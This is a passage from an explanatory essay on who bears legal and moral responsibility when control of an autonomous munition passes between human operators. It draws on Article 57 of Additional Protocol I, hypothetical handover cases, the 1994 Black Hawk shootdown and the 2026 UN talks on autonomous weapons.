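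Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so replacing one of its soldiers with another doesn't change its responsibility. Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An incoming operator who honestly didn't know about the clinic would probably not be guilty of a war crime, but her own force might still discipline her for carelessness.

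### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that attackers must take to protect civilians. After an attack has begun, the attacker must cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The article's rule on verifying targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its rule on stopping an attack doesn't specify who must comply. Lawyers usually read the rule on stopping as also covering the people who carry out the attack, since they may be the only ones who can see that something has changed. That reading covers a supervising operator with a working abort command.

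If the incoming operator notices an ambulance one minute after taking over, she has a duty to stop the attack. The article gives new operators no grace period, and she can't treat the attack as her predecessor's responsibility. If her abort command doesn't work, she has to tell someone who can stop the munition.

Other people may share the duty. Suppose the outgoing operator saw the ambulance at 17:59 and handed over at 18:00 without mentioning it. He should have stopped the attack when he saw it, and giving up control doesn't undo that failure. He should also tell the incoming operator as soon as he realises his mistake, even if he has already left the room.

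What counts as apparent is less clear when one operator knows something the other doesn't. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that people planning or carrying out attacks have to rely on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. That clearly includes an outgoing operator in the next chair, but not one who has just been killed. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which supports expecting an incoming operator to ask questions instead of waiting for a problem to appear on screen.

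The article requires her to stop the attack only once a problem is apparent, but she can suspend it earlier, while she is still checking for one.

Some major military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol. The ICRC considers the duty to stop an unlawful attack part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. But according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before the expert group adopted its September report that Türkiye did not accept the report's formulations as settled customary law. If a munition passes between operators from two allied countries, the operators may therefore have different written obligations, and they should agree beforehand on when either of them will abort.

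### The outgoing operator keeps a doubt to himself

Suppose the outgoing operator has twice rejected the northern radar as a target because it looks like a weather radar. At the handover he says only, "It's an air-defence radar." The software identifies it as a target a third time, the incoming operator lets the attack go ahead, and two technicians die.

He bears most of the blame, because he had the fact that would have changed her decision and could have passed it on in five seconds. How much he bears depends on why he kept quiet. He may have hidden the doubt because he was afraid of looking indecisive, or he may have forgotten it after nine hours on duty. If he forgot, some of the blame belongs to whoever kept him on duty that long.

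If the incoming operator asked the outgoing operator whether he had any doubts and he said no, it is hard to see what more she should have done. But if the log showed two rejected matches and she had ten quiet minutes to read it, she shares the blame.

### The incoming operator doesn't ask

Suppose the outgoing operator starts telling his replacement about the northern radar, but she cuts him off, saying she has read the log, and takes control without hearing about the stretcher. She bears most of the blame because she refused information he was offering. But he still had control when she interrupted him, and he could have kept it until she listened.

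The case is harder in a version where he never noticed the stretcher. She would have learned nothing by asking him, and the patients would have died anyway. She was just as careless, but her carelessness didn't cause the deaths. A commander deciding whether she should go on supervising weapons has good reason to treat the two versions alike, but a court deciding on punishment might not.

### The commander orders the change too late

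In the last case, the munition has selected a radar and started its dive. With 20 seconds left before the last abort point, the commander orders a specialist to take over because he wants her opinion of the signal. The transfer starts 5 seconds later and takes 12 seconds, during which neither operator can send a command. An ambulance pulls up with 10 seconds left. The outgoing operator sees it but has no link. The specialist gets the link with 3 seconds left but needs 5 to select the munition and send the stop command.

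If the commander had not ordered a handover, the outgoing operator could have noticed the ambulance, decided and aborted in about 5 seconds, with 5 to spare. The order removed the only person who could have aborted in time. Neither operator broke the duty to stop the attack, because neither was able to stop it.

If the commander didn't know that the dive had begun, more of the blame falls on the outgoing operator, who could see it and should have said so. He could also have sent the munition back to searching before he handed it over, and still obeyed the order a few seconds late. If he objected and the commander insisted, he did most of what anyone could expect of him, though he might still have aborted the dive first and explained afterwards.

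### Blame for the last person in control

In all three cases, the log would list the incoming operator, or nobody, as the person in control at the time of the strike. This worries people who study automation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it.

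A change of operator makes it even harder to assign blame fairly. It is fair to blame someone for a strike only if they could have known that it was wrong and could have stopped it. The incoming operator takes control in seconds but needs minutes to understand the situation, and may never understand it completely. For a while, she looks fully responsible on paper without having had a fair chance to act responsibly. The army may also find it convenient to blame her, since disciplining one operator is cheaper than redesigning a control station or hiring more crews.

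The reply is that even if she had never heard of the clinic, she knew that she had just arrived and that her predecessor had watched the valley for hours. By accepting control of the weapon in that position, she took on a duty to ask what she needed to know, and to stop the attack if she couldn't find out in time. On this view, she is to blame for letting the munition strike when she had reason to think she lacked information she needed, though not for lacking it.

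This reply works well for a planned change during a quiet search, when the incoming operator has time to ask questions and little is lost by stopping. It is much weaker for the reserve operator. The commander assigned her the munition after the shell hit, so she can hardly be said to have accepted it, and the person she would have asked was dead. She could still have aborted, though an operator on a ship under missile attack might not have that option.

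Operators must also be able to carry out their duty to abort without being penalised for it. If a unit criticises every operator who breaks off an attack without proof, the next operator will let a doubtful attack continue. A commander who punishes an operator for not aborting should be able to point to others who aborted without proof and suffered no penalty.

The opposite risk is that each operator successfully blames the other. The outgoing operator says the strike was not on his watch, the incoming operator says he told her nothing, and both may be telling the truth. A force can reduce this risk by making him answerable for passing on what he knew, and her for asking and for what she did afterwards.

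### The Black Hawks shot down over Iraq

Something like this happened on 14 April 1994, though the missed handover was between air controllers, not weapon operators. Two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

Controllers aboard an American AWACS, a radar aircraft, were supposed to keep track of friendly aircraft in the area. One controller looked after aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, and another looked after those inside it. The helicopter pilots called the first controller as they entered the zone. He should then have handed them over to his colleague and told them to change to the radio frequency used inside, but he did neither. They flew on through the zone on the wrong frequency, so they couldn't hear the fighter pilots, and the controller responsible for the zone was not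 controlling them.

The helicopters then flew into the mountains and disappeared from the radar. The AWACS crew, thinking they had landed, removed their symbol from the screens. About a minute later, the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, and the controller for the zone replied that he saw nothing there. Nobody on the AWACS warned the pilots, who flew past for a closer look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and fired.

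The Air Force's investigation found several causes. The pilots made a mistake, and the AWACS crew did not step in. The task force had left the Army helicopters out of its planning for other flights, and the electronic equipment failed to identify them as friendly.

Few people were satisfied with the outcome for individuals. The Air Force brought charges against one of the pilots and several AWACS officers, but only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers, was court-martialed. He was acquitted in June 1995, so nobody was convicted. The Air Force's chief of staff later decided the penalties had been too light and barred both pilots and several of the AWACS officers from flying duties for at least three years.

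This failure was spread across two controllers, their supervisors, two pilots and the staff who planned the flights. The divided duties made it worse, because each controller could reasonably regard the helicopters as the other's concern. A criminal court has to decide whether one person's conduct amounted to a crime, so Wang's acquittal doesn't mean that nobody was at fault.

The case applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because people identified the target and fired, and the missing information was about friendly aircraft, not the weapon. It is still good evidence that a handover can fail by never happening, and that it may then be very difficult to hold any one person responsible. With an autonomous weapon, there would have been no pilot to take a second look, although the second look in this case was poor.

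### How much an operator must know

Whether the incoming operator deserves blame depends partly on how much she ought to know before she lets an attack go ahead. Two groups that campaign against autonomous weapons have proposed standards. Article 36, a British organisation, asks for "adequate contextual information" and a positive action by a human operator to start an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, asks for "full contextual and situational awareness" and active thought about the attack. It also wants operators to have enough time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack quickly.

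Nobody in the valley meets ICRAC's standard if it is taken literally. The outgoing operator has watched for hours and still hasn't seen the truck that arrived behind the house. His replacement knows less than he does, so she could not lawfully supervise an attack for some time after taking over, and perhaps never. The standard would in effect require a hold after every handover, and a ship under attack could not wait that long.

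A demanding standard gives the operator a clear reason to refuse. She can easily and truthfully say, "I don't have the full picture." Under Article 36's standard, she has to claim that her information is inadequate, which is difficult when she doesn't know what is missing. The word "adequate" also lets governments and manufacturers decide how much information is enough, and they may settle on whatever their displays already show.

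A more practical test would be whether the incoming operator has every fact known to her predecessor or available at her station that could change the decision to attack. She would need to hear about the clinic, the rejected matches and the reason for the 19:00 deadline, but not about every vehicle that has passed since noon. The test would be of little use if her predecessor were suddenly injured, because she could then learn only what the station shows.

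The case of the late order shows that knowledge isn't enough. ICRAC's demands for time and a means of stopping the attack would have ruled out that handover no matter what either operator knew.

### Questions to ask before the weapon flies

Stumborg and colleagues treat continuous legal accountability as one of 13 areas of risk in autonomous systems. They want a person to be legally accountable for the system at all times, including during fast operations. Besides their questions about inherited machine decisions and gaps between controllers, which came up earlier, they ask several others that bear on a change of operator.

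One question is whether anyone can transfer control without specific authorisation from the person accountable for the system. Requiring this authorisation would stop an allied station from taking control of a stray munition on its own initiative. It would also stop the reserve operator from taking over if the shell had killed the accountable person, so the commander would have to authorise her in advance.

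Another question is whether everyone involved knows which actions transfer accountability to or from them. In the 18:00 shift change, logging in, the roster and leaving the room could each have seemed to transfer it. Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether the system clearly shows the operator that control has moved, and whether allied commanders and operators understand what sharing accountability means when control passes between their forces.

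Their list also includes the question of whether every operator is accountable for the outcome, even one who handled only part of the mission. Holding every operator accountable would prevent the Black Hawk problem, in which each controller could say the matter fell in the other's area. But it seems unfair to hold the launch crew accountable for a strike three hours later on a target they never saw, and people may take less care when a dozen others are equally accountable. It would be fairer to hold the launch crew accountable for their settings and briefing.

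The questions on accountability cover whether a person learns about decisions the machine made in an earlier phase, but not whether she learns about her human predecessor's doubts. They also cover communication between operators who are each accountable for different functions, which is closely related. A force that used these questions as a checklist would need to add one about what the outgoing operator had seen and rejected.

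### What the September text requires

International rules could settle some of this, but they are still very general. The expert group's September 2026 report sets out elements for a possible future instrument. It creates no new obligations by itself, as Türkiye stated for the record.

When the group's chair presented the report the following week, he said it covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which could presumably include setting a weapon's limits before launch.

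The chair's summary does not cover replacing one operator with another, and according to the United Nations transcript, no delegation raised the subject in the discussion that followed. If the report covers handovers, it probably does so through these general requirements. An operator who took over ten seconds ago and understands nothing would seem to fall short of them, but the report has no threshold for deciding this.

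The ICRC told the same meeting that the report affirms that accountability for decisions cannot pass to a machine. This rules out the excuse that the munition chose the target by itself, but it doesn't help to divide responsibility between two people. An earlier draft came a little closer by mentioning a "chain of human command and control", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made to the group in March. But a chain of command connects an operator to the commander above him, while a handover moves control sideways to another operator.

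Negotiators removed some requirements that would have been more useful. In August, the ICRC had asked states to keep a provision requiring that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final text omits all four requirements, and Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Traceability matters most after a handover, because investigators need to reconstruct who had control, what they changed and what they could see. States can still require event logs under their own rules.

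Norway regretted the loss of another provision, which would have required a person to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. If the munition widened its own search area at 17:50 and a new operator took over at 18:00, somebody would have had to approve the change under that provision, so the new operator could have asked who had approved it and why. France said experts still had to work out how to implement accountability in practice.

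### Two more years

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, states had to decide what to do with the report. They gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. According to A News, the group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Until then, existing humanitarian law continues to apply, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Article 57 therefore remains the main written rule for states that have joined Additional Protocol I.

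The mandate uses "develop" as a compromise because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The article reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

The two opponents had given different reasons in September. Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies, so he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians. He wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The American delegate was more open to detailed work, and asked for several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. The United States also proposed that states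 voluntarily describe how they carry out their legal obligations. These descriptions could include handover procedures, although no state would have to disclose a weak one.

Supporters of a treaty think the time for discussion is over. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states backed negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the weapons convention, a majority of its members. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with bans and regulations. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), drawing on an Associated Press story, reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed binding negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would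 not resolve the outstanding issues.

Singapore also hoped for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out of it. This is a serious problem for a rule on handovers because those states are the most likely to have weapons that stay in the air through a change of shift. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can also block such a rule. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would avoid the veto, but those states could decline to join.

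The ICRC said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. In its August paper, the ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. This would rule out targeting a house because soldiers are using it.

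That restriction would make some handovers safer, even though it isn't about handovers. An incoming operator would no longer need to know whether soldiers were still inside a house, because the munition could not attack the house. She would still need to hear about the clinic next to the radar, and about her predecessor's suspicion that the radar was a weather radar.
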